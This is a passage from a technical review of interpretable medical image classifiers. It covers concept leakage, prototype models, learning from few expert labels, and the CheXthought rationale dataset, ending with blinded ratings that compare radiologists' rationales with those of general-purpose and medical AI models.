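An attribute score can carry information that its name does not suggest, a problem called leakage. Suppose the first part of the model gives "lung edge visible" a score of 0.9 when the image also contains a chest drain and 0.7 when it doesn't. Both scores mean "visible", so the attribute accuracy is perfect. But the second part can learn to treat 0.9 as much stronger evidence than 0.7. The diagnosis then depends on the drain, which isn't in the list of attributes. When leakage is strong, the attribute layer acts like any other layer of the network and explains nothing, according to *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026).

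Joint training encourages leakage because any useful information in the scores can lower the diagnosis loss. Sequential training encourages it less, but the second part can still learn to use extra information in the scores. Independent training prevents the second part from learning to do this.

*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage for attribute $i$ as

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

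Here $c_i$ is the expert's value, $\hat c_i$ is the predicted score and $y$ is the diagnosis. $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the diagnosis, and $I$ is how much knowing the attribute reduces it. If the expert's value removes 50 percent of the uncertainty and the predicted score removes 70 percent, the leakage is 0.2.

A low leakage value does not prove that the diagnosis depends on the attributes. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), average leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and only 0.002 for a design called ECBM. But ECBM predicts the label from the image rather than from its attributes, so its attribute scores cannot leak information into the prediction.

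Two other tests apply to the whole model. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the attribute labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images, so a model that classifies through its attributes should perform at chance level. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compares a simple classifier's performance on exact scores and on rounded ones. Some of the difference may be legitimate, since a score of 0.55 can reflect real doubt about a faint lung edge. Both papers used everyday photographs, but developers could run either test on medical images.

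Leakage also makes corrections less reliable. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about the diagnosis from leakage between attributes. If a nodule's roundness score also carries information about its spikes (spiculation), a radiologist who corrects the spiculation score leaves part of the error in place.

Rounding the scores before passing them to the second part prevents this leakage, but also discards genuine uncertainty. A more flexible second part may help too. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models* identifies the usual weighted sum as a major source of leakage. The artificial nodules illustrate how this could happen. A weighted sum can't express their rule for roundness, so joint training could compensate by encoding the combined effect of roundness and internal structure in the roundness score.

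#### HierViT and its prototypes

HierViT adds example images to the attribute scores. Gallée, Beer and Götz (2025), in *Hierarchical Vision Transformer with Prototypes for Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, built it on a transformer with a separate layer for each attribute. Each layer produces a vector of several hundred numbers, and a simple formula turns the vector into the displayed score. For every possible value of an attribute, the model also learns 16 reference vectors, or prototypes. After a warm-up period, the total loss is

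$$L = L_{\text{diagnosis}} + L_{\text{attributes}} + L_{\text{outline}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{prototypes}}.$$

The last term is the average distance between an image's attribute vectors and the prototypes for the correct values. On every second pass through the data, the program pairs each prototype with the training image whose vector is closest, and a radiologist sees that image. The outline term trains the network to redraw a radiologist's outline of the nodule.

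On LIDC-IDRI, HierViT's malignancy rating was within one point of the radiologists' average for 94.8 percent of images, compared with 91.6 percent for a jointly trained concept bottleneck model. Without attribute labels, HierViT scored 93.7 percent. Gallée and colleagues suggest that attribute labels help diagnosis, but the 1.1-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation across the five groups of test patients (1.4 with the labels and 2.5 without). Removing the outline term raised the score to 95.6 percent.

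HierViT bases its diagnosis on the attribute vectors, not on the scores that the radiologist sees. A vector of several hundred numbers can carry far more information than a single score, so HierViT has much more room for leakage than a model that passes on one number per attribute. A stricter variant replaces each vector with its nearest prototype before the diagnosis. Its malignancy accuracy was 94.4 percent, and average attribute accuracy fell from 95 to 92 percent. That loss seems worthwhile for anyone who wants the displayed examples to affect the diagnosis, because this variant makes the diagnosis from the prototypes themselves.

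Gallée and colleagues also looked at images on which the model got an attribute wrong. When it got the calcification score wrong, its malignancy rating was right only 52.6 percent of the time. They take this as a sign that the diagnosis depends on calcification, but an unusual nodule could also cause both errors independently. Correcting the attributes tests this dependence more directly. It raised overall accuracy to at most 95.6 percent, with no further gain after three corrections.

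### Attributes and regions together: the melanoma classifier

Chanda and colleagues combined both kinds of label in the melanoma classifier that clinicians later tested. Their 3,611 images show 1,981 biopsied skin lesions, each either a melanoma or a harmless mole. The 14 dermatologists knew each lesion's diagnosis and explained it by choosing from a list of ten signs of melanoma and eight signs of a mole. They also marked where each chosen sign appeared.

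The network, a ResNet50, predicts these attributes and not the diagnosis. The fixed rule of at least two melanoma signs then determines the diagnosis. The loss is

$$L = 1 \times L_{\text{attributes}} + 10 \times L_{\text{Dice}},$$

where the Dice loss compares the Grad-CAM heatmap for each attribute with the dermatologists' region for it. If an attribute is absent, the target region is empty. The printed Dice formula then gives a loss of 1 for every heatmap that marks anything at all, so it can't push the heatmap towards blank. Adding a small constant to the top and bottom of the fraction solves this, and Chanda and colleagues did so when they measured overlap.

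The classifier had a balanced accuracy of 81 percent on the test images, compared with 80 percent for an ordinary network. The average heatmap value inside the lesion was 35.9 times the value outside, compared with 4.1 times for the ordinary network. Overlap with the regions that clinicians marked in the reader study rose from 0.39 to 0.48 on the Dice scale, where 1 is a perfect match.

Chanda and colleagues also pasted pictures of two rulers onto the test images, because rulers are a known shortcut in skin photographs. The first ruler changed the new classifier's output by 0.001 on average and the ordinary network's by 0.006. The second changed the new classifier's output by 0.018 and the ordinary network's by 0.032. But the comparison favours the new classifier, because its figure is an average over all its attribute scores, which can hide a large change in one of them.

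The network also learned one dermatologist's habit of choosing "melanoma simulator" for most of the moles. This label became the classifier's most common explanation for a mole, and many of the clinicians in the reader study disagreed with it. The term means a mole that looks like a melanoma, so a dermatologist can apply it only after learning the diagnosis. A network can predict such a label from anything that predicts the diagnosis, including a shortcut.

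#### Why the classifier changed

The first version of the network could learn only from images that dermatologists had explained. Chanda and colleagues concluded that this had limited its accuracy on new images, so for their eye-tracking study they gave the network two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for the attributes. Every training image now contributes a diagnosis loss, and images with explanation labels also contribute attribute and Dice losses. This let the team train on lesions from a second collection that had biopsy results but no explanations.

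The new version had a balanced accuracy of 86.5 percent on images from the same sources as its training data, compared with 83.6 percent for an ordinary ResNet50. On images from a separate clinic, the new version scored 76.9 percent and the ResNet50 scored 77.1 percent. The earlier 81 percent came from different test images, so it is unclear how much the extra training data helped.

Cheap diagnosis labels improved the training set, but the change removed the only link the design had guaranteed, the one between the attributes and the diagnosis. These figures don't measure that loss. In the first version, the attributes determined the diagnosis through the rule of two. In the second, the network predicts the attributes and the diagnosis side by side, so it could report melanoma while listing the signs of a harmless mole.

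### What the training can guarantee

These designs can guarantee at most the link from attributes to diagnosis. If the second part of a model receives only rounded attribute values, two images with the same values must get the same diagnosis. No design guarantees that the first part identifies the attributes from the right evidence in the image. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows models that correctly identify a lamp's shade or a cat's leg while their heatmaps peak on the lamp's stem or the background.

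Attribute labels may not remove a shortcut either. Koh and colleagues gave each bird species its own kind of background in training, then changed the backgrounds for testing. Concept bottleneck models misclassified 48 to 50 percent of the birds, compared with 63 percent for an ordinary network. They credit the advantage to many species sharing each attribute, so that each one appeared against many backgrounds in training. The pneumothorax classifier would not have this help, because the chest drain predicts "lung edge visible" about as well as it predicts the disease.

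Region supervision guarantees even less, because a network can lower the penalty without changing which features its diagnosis depends on. Each heatmap cell depends on pixels well outside it, so the network could carry information about the drain into the cells along the lung edge. The heatmap would then match the radiologist's outline while the diagnosis still depended on the drain. The brain tumour results of Akter and colleagues do not rule out a similar possibility.

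For the same reason, a heatmap that matches the expert's outline is weaker evidence that a network relies on the lesion if the network was trained on such outlines. Suppose that after ordinary training, the heatmap falls on the lesion for 60 percent of networks that rely on the lesion and 10 percent of those that rely on a shortcut. If both kinds are equally common, a network with a matching heatmap has an 86 percent chance of relying on the lesion. If training on outlines raises these shares to 90 and 80 percent, that chance falls to 53 percent. Testing on new patients doesn't solve this if they resemble the training patients, because the network has learned to produce matching heatmaps for similar images.

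A developer can instead train a model to depend on the region an expert marked. Yan and colleagues blur the region marked for an attribute and use a loss that trains the model to lower that attribute's score. They also blur control regions of similar size and train the model to keep the score the same. In a later test that used a different method to remove regions, removing the marked region lowered scores by 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.10 to 0.84 without this part of the training. Removing control regions lowered scores by at most 0.21 standard deviations, with or without it.

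Their datasets contain images of objects, animals, faces and buildings, so the method still needs to be tested on medical images. It also depends on the choice of control regions. If none of them covered the drain, blurring the lung edge and a patch of healthy lung would teach the pneumothorax classifier nothing about the drain.

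## How well can models learn from few expert labels?

Most medical image collections have a diagnosis for every image and an explanation label for few or none. A developer can still train on all of them by switching off the explanation part of the loss wherever the label is missing, as Chanda and colleagues did for their second melanoma classifier. Gallée, Beer and Götz (2023), in *Interpretable Medical Image Classification using Prototype Learning and Privileged Information*, give the rule for Proto-Caps, the prototype model for lung nodules, as

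$$L_{\text{attributes}} = (1-b)\sum_a (Y_a - O_a)^2.$$

Here $Y_a$ is the radiologists' average rating for attribute $a$, $O_a$ is the model's score, and $b$ is 1 for an image without attribute labels and 0 otherwise. An image with a diagnosis loss of 0.4 and an attribute loss of 0.9 contributes 1.3 to the total loss. Without attribute labels, the same image would contribute 0.4.

When labels are very scarce, the attributes have little influence on training. In the main experiment below, 20 of 19,713 training samples have attribute labels, or about 0.1 percent. With batches of 128 images, the size used for Proto-Caps, about seven batches in eight would contain no attribute label. The diagnosis loss adjusts the network in every batch, so the unit named "spiculation" may come to represent whatever predicts cancer.

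A small random sample can also miss some ratings. If 5 percent of nodules have a certain rating, a random sample of 20 nodules has a 36 percent chance of including none with that rating. If 2 percent of nodules have it, the chance is 67 percent.

Gallée and colleagues removed attribute labels from Proto-Caps at random and kept all the malignancy labels:

| Attribute labels kept | Average attribute accuracy | Malignancy accuracy |
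|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92.4% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 92.7% | 92.4% |
| 1% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| None | – | 92.4% |

Cutting the labels to 10 percent made almost no difference. With 1 percent, the model's diagnoses were slightly worse than with none, and its accuracy on the nodule's margin varied widely across the five groups of test patients (mean 79.9 percent, standard deviation 13.1). Gallée and colleagues blame uneven coverage of attribute values and suggest choosing which nodules to label, for instance by including extreme cases.

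### Twenty labelled samples and 2,000 synthetic nodules

In *Minimum Data, Maximum Impact*, Gallée and colleagues tried to make up for the shortage of expert-labeled images with artificial ones. They generated these with a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise that has been added to real images. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

The program feeds the eight attribute ratings of the 20 labelled samples into the middle of the generator, where they influence the generated image. It skips that step for all the other training images, so the generator learns from them what nodules look like but nothing about attributes. The team then used the generator to produce 2,000 nodules with chosen attribute values and used those values as labels. Random combinations of values gave poor images, so they combined values from real nodules. They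 also gave each synthetic nodule the malignancy rating that its attributes implied.

The team added these images to the training data for HierViT, the transformer-based prototype model, and for a concept bottleneck model. Every real image kept its malignancy label. The table shows the accuracy for attributes and malignancy.

| Images with attribute labels | HierViT, attributes | HierViT, malignancy | Bottleneck, attributes | Bottleneck, malignancy |
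|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 real | 80.1% | 90.9% | 19.1% | 91.4% |
| 20 real, 2,000 synthetic (generator saw only labelled images) | 92.9% | 92.0% | 27.0% | 77.2% |
| 20 real, 2,000 synthetic (generator also saw unlabelled images) | 93.5% | 92.7% | 49.5% | 78.1% |
| 19,713 real | 95.0% | 94.8% | about 94% | 91.6% |

The synthetic images closed most of the gap for HierViT's attributes. In the separate HierViT study, Gallée and colleagues trained the model with 1,907 real attribute labels and no synthetic images, and it reached 92.7 percent on attributes and 92.9 percent on malignancy. HierViT therefore did about as well with 20 labels and a generator as it did with 1,907 labels.

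About two thirds of the improvement came from texture, sphericity and calcification. With only 20 labels, accuracy on texture averaged 57.3 percent with a standard deviation of 41.4, so some of the five training runs must have failed almost completely. The synthetic images seem to have helped largely by preventing such failures.

The gain in diagnosis is less certain, because it was 1.8 percentage points and the standard deviations between runs were 3.6 and 1.6. The published confidence intervals extend only 0.3 points either side, but they do not account for many samples showing the same nodule. HierViT reached 93.7 percent without any attribute labels, which is higher still, so a developer who wants only a diagnosis has no clear reason to add the synthetic images.

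#### What counts as correct, and as a sample

Like the FunnyNodules results, these accuracies count a rating as correct if it is within one point, here of the radiologists' average, so a model that always gave the middle rating would often be right. Internal structure is even easier to predict, because 98.9 percent of the data have the lowest rating. Without that attribute, HierViT averages 77.3 percent with 20 labels, 92.6 percent with the synthetic images and 94.3 percent with all labels, so the comparison still holds. But the measure may be too lenient to show smaller differences. When the team used 200 real labels instead of 20 alongside 2,000 synthetic images, attribute accuracy was 93.2 percent, no better than with 20.

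Counting only 20 samples also understates the experts' work. Each sample is an image of a nodule paired with one radiologist's outline, but its ratings are averages over every radiologist who rated that nodule. The dataset keeps only nodules that at least three radiologists marked, so 20 samples of different nodules represent at least 60 readings and 480 attribute ratings. The malignancy labels on the other 19,693 samples are also radiologists' ratings, and the program used radiologists' outlines to crop the images.

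#### The concept bottleneck model's failure

With 20 labels, the concept bottleneck model diagnosed as well as it did with the full set, but only 19.1 percent of its attribute scores were correct. For internal structure, it scored 20.2 percent, whereas giving every nodule the lowest rating would have scored about 99 percent. The model's eight attribute units evidently encoded information about malignancy rather than the attributes they were named after. Diagnostic accuracy alone would not have shown a radiologist that the displayed reasons were mostly wrong.

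Adding synthetic images improved attribute prediction but lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 13 points. Gallée and colleagues say only that the model is not robust. One possible cause is that the eight units must represent attributes on synthetic images but need only predict malignancy on nearly all real ones. If the network can distinguish the two kinds of image, it may learn a different code for each, and its small final part must then handle both. HierViT has more room to encode information because it passes on long vectors instead of eight numbers. The model reached 91.6 percent when every image had attribute labels, so the eight attributes themselves are not the obstacle. This kind of model also needed far more data than the others to diagnose well on the artificial images of FunnyNodules.

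#### Why more synthetic images did worse

With 20,000 synthetic images instead of 2,000, HierViT's accuracy fell to 91.9 percent on attributes and 90.3 percent on malignancy. Gallée and colleagues suggest that too many synthetic images introduce noise. This is plausible because the synthetic share of the training data rose from 9 to 50 percent, so half of the malignancy labels were now inferred. The additional images also contained no new expert knowledge, because the generator had learned about attributes only from the same 20 samples. If it had learned to draw lobulation wrongly, the larger set would repeat that error ten times as often.

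Nobody appears to have checked for such mistakes. Seven clinicians tried to pick the real image in each of 50 pairs, and the four senior radiologists found this harder as the generator's training data increased. But a nodule can look real and still have a smooth edge when it is labeled "marked spiculation". To find that error, radiologists would have to rate the synthetic nodules' attributes without seeing the labels. Thin spikes may also be missing or blurred, because the generator's images are only 32 by 32 pixels, while HierViT takes images of 224 by 224.

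### Using what is known about each disease

Radiologists know roughly how often each attribute occurs in benign and malignant lesions, and a developer can use these frequencies in place of labels on individual images. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (Ma and Gilhuijs, 2026) did this for breast masses and calcifications on mammograms and for lung nodules on CT.

Suppose 60 percent of malignant masses and 10 percent of benign ones have spiculated margins. For the malignant images without attribute labels in a batch, the program averages the model's scores for spiculation and penalises the distance from 0.6. For benign images, the target is 0.1. With $\hat c_i$ for the predicted attribute scores, $\pi_y$ for the expected frequencies in class $y$, and $U_y$ for the unlabelled images of that class, the penalty for each class is

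$$\text{BCE}\Big(\frac{1}{|U_y|}\sum_{i\in U_y}\hat c_i,\ \pi_y\Big),$$

where BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a standard loss for probabilities.

The frequencies also set the starting weights of the part that turns attributes into a diagnosis. The weight for an attribute is the log-odds of cancer when it is present minus the log-odds when it is absent. With 60 of 100 malignant masses and 10 of 100 benign masses spiculated, the weight for spiculation is ln(60/10) − ln(40/90) = 2.6. Because this weight starts out positive, training on a malignant mass tends to raise the spiculation score. A random starting weight could be negative, and the same training would then lower the score.

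With attribute labels for 10 percent of patients, the average AUROC for attributes improved on all three tasks:

| Lesion | Ordinary concept bottleneck model | With frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 0.619 | 0.741 |
| Breast calcifications | 0.650 | 0.787 |
| Lung nodules | 0.597 | 0.642 |

Most of the gain came from the starting weights. Averaged over runs with 0 to 20 percent of the labels, the AUROC for masses was 0.716 with both techniques, 0.719 without the penalty and 0.653 with random starting weights. An ordinary model scored 0.585.

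Frequencies don't specify which images have an attribute. Five malignant masses scored 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 average 0.6, but so do five masses scored 0.6 each. A model could meet both targets by giving every malignant mass a "spiculation" score of 0.6 and every benign one 0.1, so that the score reflected only the diagnosis. In the example above, that score would have an AUROC of 0.77 for spiculation even if the model had never detected a spike. This calculation assumes a perfect diagnosis, which no model achieves, but it shows that 0.741 is weak evidence that the model detects the attributes. A fairer test would measure the AUROC separately for malignant and benign lesions.

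The problem is worse for attributes that nearly coincide with a diagnosis. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis* (2025) uses the frequency of each attribute in each class of skin lesion or white blood cell, with no attribute labels on individual images. For an atypical pigment network in melanoma, that frequency is 0.97. The method's attribute accuracy was more than 30 percent above that of zero-shot models, which receive no training on the task.

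Ma and Gilhuijs calculated their best-performing frequencies from the attribute labels of all the training patients, including those whose labels the model otherwise never saw. So "10 percent annotation" still depended on statistics from a fully labelled dataset. For masses, frequencies based on general radiological knowledge gave an average AUROC of 0.681 and kept about three quarters of the gain over the ordinary model. This result is more useful to a hospital with no labelled collection, though general frequencies may not fit its patients.

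One alternative is to ask a vision-language model whether a margin is spiculated. Ma and Gilhuijs tested Mammo-CLIP on the mammograms and CT-CLIP on the nodules, without further training, and both had attribute AUROCs of around 0.50, which is chance. These models were trained to match whole scans with reports, and reports contain little about the shape of one small lesion. The result doesn't show how well a current general-purpose model would do.

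### Learning from unlabelled images first

Another approach is to train most of the network on images alone, so that only a small part has to be learned from the few labels. Lu, Yin and colleagues (2022) took this approach with cRedAnno, described in *Reducing Annotation Need in Self-Explanatory Models for Lung Nodule Diagnosis*. They first trained the network, without labels, to give matching outputs for different crops of the same nodule. They then froze it and used labels to train one simple layer for each attribute and one for malignancy.

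The training set contained 518 nodules. With 1 percent of the annotations, cRedAnno's attribute scores were within one point for 90 to 96 percent of test images, depending on the attribute. It classified nodules as benign or malignant with 86.1 percent accuracy, compared with 74.4 percent for an ordinary network trained on the same labels. With all the annotations, the two were much closer, at 88.3 and 86.7 percent.

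Each annotation supplied one image. At three or four annotations per nodule, 1 percent is about 16 to 21 images, as few as in the synthetic-image study. The test was also stricter in one way, because Lu and colleagues removed the malignancy labels along with the attribute labels. But they followed the usual practice of dropping nodules with an indeterminate malignancy rating, so even the "unlabelled" images were selected using radiologists' ratings.

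cRedAnno uses similarity between images in place of expert judgment. This works for an attribute only if the network gives similar features to nodules that share it. The final layer receives these image features alongside the attribute scores, so it can make a diagnosis without using the scores. cRedAnno may therefore describe a nodule correctly but base its diagnosis on other features.

*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) uses a pretrained model to measure how similar images are. A Gaussian process then predicts labels for new images from labelled images nearby in the model's feature space, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. On photographs of skin lesions, 340 labelled images (4.8 percent of the training set) gave an average F1 of about 0.67. Three methods that took their labels from vision-language models scored 0.42, and a concept bottleneck model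 trained on all the labels scored 0.65.

However, the seven "concepts" in this test are types of lesion, such as melanoma, and the type almost determines whether the lesion is malignant, which is the final task. The experiment shows that a few labels can spread well through a feature space, but not that the method can learn visual signs such as an irregular pigment network.

### Choosing which images to label

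A developer can also try to get more from each label by choosing which images experts label, a strategy called active learning. *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis* (Wang, Uddin and Santosh, 2026) combines active learning with training on regions marked by experts. Its classifier averages the features of a few labelled examples of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. During training, a Dice loss with a weight of 0.1 pushes the classifier's Grad-CAM heatmap towards the region the expert marked.

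All three of their tasks have three classes, so guessing gives 33 percent accuracy. With five examples per class, training on experts' regions raised accuracy from 89.2 to 92.1 percent on brain MRI, from 56.2 to 76.1 percent on VinDr-CXR and from 51.0 to 62.1 percent on X-rays of COVID-19 patients. With one example per class, it raised accuracy on MRI from 75.2 to 79.0 percent but slightly lowered it on both sets of X-rays. The classifier compares only five examples per class at a time, but training repeats this up to 1,500 times with newly sampled images, so it uses many more than 15 labels.

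The large gain on VinDr-CXR needs confirmation. In the main comparison, the best result with three examples per class is 56.5 percent, but a separate test of the loss weight, also with three examples, gives 73.3 percent. When Wang and colleagues scrambled the heatmaps before comparing them with the experts' regions, accuracy on VinDr-CXR was 60.4 percent, still above the 56.2 percent reached without training on this comparison. At least a little of the improvement may therefore be unrelated to what the experts marked.

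For active learning, the team started with 200 random images and added the 120 highest-scoring ones in each of four rounds, for a total of 680. The score of an image $x$ is

$$S(x) = \lambda H(x) + (1-\lambda)D(x),$$

where $H$ measures how unsure the classifier is and $D$ is the Dice loss between its heatmap and the expert's region. With λ = 0.5, an image on which the classifier is completely undecided but the heatmap fits well ($H$ = 1.1, $D$ = 0.2) scores 0.65. So does an image with a confident prediction and a poor heatmap ($H$ = 0.4, $D$ = 0.9).

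| How the 680 images were chosen | Brain MRI | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.0% | 45.5% |
| By uncertainty alone | 72.3% | 48.4% |
| By heatmap mismatch alone | 71.6% | 49.7% |
| By both | 76.9% | 52.4% |

The program can't compute $D$ without an expert's region for every candidate image, including the ones it then rejects, so the full method reduces the amount of training data but not the amount of outlining. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is meant for choosing from collections that are already annotated, yet they also credit it with substantial reductions in annotation cost. Selecting images by uncertainty alone needs no regions in advance, and on brain MRI it accounted for 14 of the 19 points gained over random choice. A hospital that starts without outlines could use that version and ask radiologists to mark only the chosen images. However, a classifier that relies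 on a shortcut can be confidently wrong, and selecting by uncertainty would never pick those images.

Outlines may be easier to cut back on than attribute labels. Yan and colleagues kept all the attribute labels for their everyday photographs but only 5 percent of the outlined regions, and their model still achieved 83 to 100 percent of the score for locating attributes that it had reached with all the outlines. Nobody has yet shown this with their method on medical images.

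### Written explanations from 35 examples

*WeNLEX* needs only five written rationales for each of seven diagnoses on chest X-rays, or 35 in all. Ordinary training compares each generated sentence with a radiologist's sentence about the same image. WeNLEX only requires the generated sentences for a diagnosis to resemble the five examples as a group. The program turns every sentence into a vector and computes

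$$\overline{k}(\text{generated, generated}) + \overline{k}(\text{example, example}) - 2\,\overline{k}(\text{generated, example}),$$

where $\overline{k}$ is the average similarity between two groups of vectors. The result is close to zero when the generated sentences are as similar to the examples as each group is to itself.

That makes the sentences sound like a radiologist's but doesn't connect them to the image. To connect them, a second network draws an image from the sentence's vector, and the classifier processes the drawing. Training uses the classifier's response in place of the missing expert, rewarding sentences whose drawings produce features similar to the original X-ray's and lead to the same diagnosis.

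A weakness of this substitute is that the second network receives a vector of 768 numbers instead of the words. The vector could contain details about the X-ray that are lost when the program converts it into a sentence. Training would then reward a faithful vector even though the radiologist read an uninformative sentence, a problem similar to leakage in attribute scores.

The results don't clearly show success or failure. One score measures whether a sentence names the evidence that the classifier predicted. It was 9.4 out of 100 for WeNLEX with a finished classifier, 10.6 when the classifier trained alongside it, and 10.4 for a model trained on all 35,600 rationales. The 35 examples were enough to match full supervision, but all three scores were very low. In another test, a program blanked out the region that a sentence described. The classifier then changed its answer 91 percent of the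 time for WeNLEX and 98 percent for the fully supervised model. Without a comparison with random regions, neither figure shows that the sentences identify the right evidence.

Using 10 or 20 examples per diagnosis instead of five brought no clear improvement, probably because the examples mainly teach style. When the team had GPT-4o rewrite them in plain language, the model learned to write plainer sentences. The examples came from the rationales that Kayser and colleagues extracted from reports, so they required no additional expert time, but they are often vague.

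### Labels for testing

Saving labels in training doesn't reduce the number needed to find out whether the explanations are any good. In most of these studies, the test set had far more explanation labels than the training set:

| Study | Labels for training | Labels for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Gallée and colleagues, synthetic nodules | 20 samples | 27,379 samples over five rounds |
| Ma and Gilhuijs, breast masses | about 130 lesions, plus frequencies | 377 lesions |
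| Lu and colleagues | about 16 to 21 images | 212 nodules |
| Debole and colleagues, skin lesions | 340 images | about 2,000 images |
| Wang and colleagues | 680 images, plus regions for all candidates | number not given |
| *WeNLEX* | 35 rationales | 647 rationales |

The researchers took fully labelled datasets and hid most of the training labels, so they still had enough labels to test their models. A hospital with only 20 labelled nodules could train a model but could hardly test it. If the model got spiculation right on 19 of 20 test nodules, the 95 percent interval for its accuracy would run from 76 to 99 percent. That range includes both the 80.1 percent that HierViT averaged without synthetic images and the 93.5 percent it averaged with them.

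Reliably distinguishing those two accuracies would take a separate set of about 95 nodules for each model. Distinguishing 93.5 percent from the 95.0 percent reached with full labels would take about 3,800 per model, although testing both models on the same nodules would reduce this. Since training on 200 labels worked no better than training on 20 in the synthetic-image study, a team that can get 200 labelled nodules should probably train on a small, varied selection and keep most of the rest for testing.

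## What does large-scale expert annotation achieve?

Another response to scarce explanation labels is to collect far more of them. CheXthought, which Sharma and colleagues released in April 2026, contains 103,592 spoken rationales from 501 radiologists and trainees for 50,312 chest X-rays, each with a trace of where the reader pointed while speaking. Models trained on it diagnosed better and wrote better rationales, but their heatmaps did not match the radiologists' traces any more closely.

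### A cursor instead of an eye tracker

In the study described in *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), each radiologist had to wear a sticker on the forehead during eye tracking and keep it 55 to 65 centimetres from a camera. They also had to look at 13 targets so that the system could match eye positions to points on the screen. In the main phase, an experimenter repeated this calibration every 25 cases and after every break.

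CheXthought's readers worked in a web browser, moving the cursor over the parts of the X-ray they were examining while they explained their reasoning aloud. A form listed the topics to cover, including image quality, tubes and devices, sources of doubt, and the evidence for each final finding. The software rejected empty or incomplete submissions, and a panel of 20 senior radiologists reviewed the rest.

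A cursor trace is much coarser than an eye-tracking record. CheXthought has about 64 points per rationale, or one every 6.5 seconds, whereas the REFLACX eye tracker took 1,000 readings a second. People usually shift their gaze several times a second, so the trace misses most glances. It records where readers chose to point, which may make it a better explanation label, since the eye also passes over places that don't matter. *Attention and Information Acquisition* reports a high correlation between mouse clicks and eye movements, but the images were natural scenes, laboratory images and websites, not X-rays.

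Radiologists also examine healthy areas, so neither kind of record is an outline of the disease. In REFLACX, a map of the radiologist's gaze had a correlation of 0.380 with the abnormalities the radiologist then marked. A map of the average gaze over all X-rays reached 0.326, so the gaze on a particular image added little information about where its disease was.

### Nearly 12,000 hours

At the mean of 6.9 minutes per rationale, the total effort was

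$$103{,}592 \times 6.9 \text{ minutes} \approx 11{,}900 \text{ hours}.$$

One person working 40 hours a week would need almost six years, not counting the panel's review. At the $150 an hour assumed earlier, the work would cost about $1.8 million.

The organisers instead offered authorship to everyone who completed 100 cases, according to an October 2025 recruitment notice, *Global Dataset Project from Stanford Radiology & RSNA* (Sharma, 2025), which did not mention payment. The notice estimated two to three hours of work, but 100 cases take 11.5 hours at 6.9 minutes each. A hospital or company that wants to keep its labels private would find it hard to recruit annotators this way, because it has no publication to offer.

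### How far the readers agreed

Sharma and colleagues measured agreement on 22,712 of the X-rays. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.92 for pneumothorax down to 0.30 for pneumonia and 0.23 for "pleural other", a category that combines thickening, plaques, calcification and scarring of the lung's lining. Readers tended to name the specific change instead of the category. Reducing this kind of disagreement requires a better definition, because adding readers only makes the measurement of it more precise.

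The higher values are surprising. For REFLACX, five specialists in chest radiology read the same X-rays in two preliminary rounds and agreed much less:

| Finding | CheXthought | REFLACX, round 1 | REFLACX, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Edema | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Atelectasis | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Consolidation | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

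The REFLACX rounds had only 59 and 50 X-rays, so their values are imprecise, especially for pneumothorax. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues also counted findings that a radiologist considered merely possible, which may have lowered agreement.

Another difference is that the REFLACX radiologists had no report to consult, whereas CheXthought's readers could open the hospital's original report after about two minutes. The median rationale took 5.3 minutes, so a typical reader had access to the report for more than half of that time. Readers who consult the same report will probably agree more than readers who have no report.

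Access to the report can't explain everything, because readers mentioned only 55.4 percent of the pneumothoraces that the reports recorded. The kappa of 0.92 also seems inconsistent with the results on 300 test X-rays, where the readers' average rate of disagreement about pneumothorax was 37.6 percent, the highest for any finding. Given how rarely readers mentioned a pneumothorax, a kappa of 0.92 implies that two readers would disagree on only about 15 percent of the X-rays on which at least one of them reported it. The test X-rays may have been unusually difficult, but until someone explains the gap, 0.92 is a doubtful estimate of how well radiologists agree.

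The traces had a mean IoU of 0.60, compared with about 0.43 for the boxes that pairs of radiologists drew in CheXTemporal. But the median was 0.62 both for X-rays with a pleural effusion and for X-rays with no finding. On an X-ray without disease, the overlap can only reflect a shared habit of checking the lungs and heart.

Broad traces also overlap by chance. Sharma and colleagues divided the image into 16 zones, and about a third of the traces covered an average of nearly 12 of them. Two readers who each picked 12 zones at random would share 9 on average and together cover 15, for an IoU of 0.60. The actual comparison used finer maps, on which chance overlap may be lower. Comparing traces from unrelated X-rays would measure chance overlap on these maps.

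### Blinded ratings of the rationales

Three radiologists who had not contributed to the dataset rated rationales for 300 X-rays, half of them normal, on a scale from 1 to 5. They did not know the source of each rationale. Some rationales came from CheXthought, and the others came from two older general-purpose models, GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the medical model MedGemma 1.5.

| Source | Completeness | Support for conclusions | Absence of invented findings | Location | Overall |
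|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXthought readers | 4.67 | 4.84 | 4.88 | 4.88 | 4.81 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.25 | 4.37 | 4.19 | 3.79 | 4.14 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 4.17 | 3.99 | 4.12 | 4.34 | 4.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.03 | 4.26 | 3.83 | 3.50 | 3.89 |

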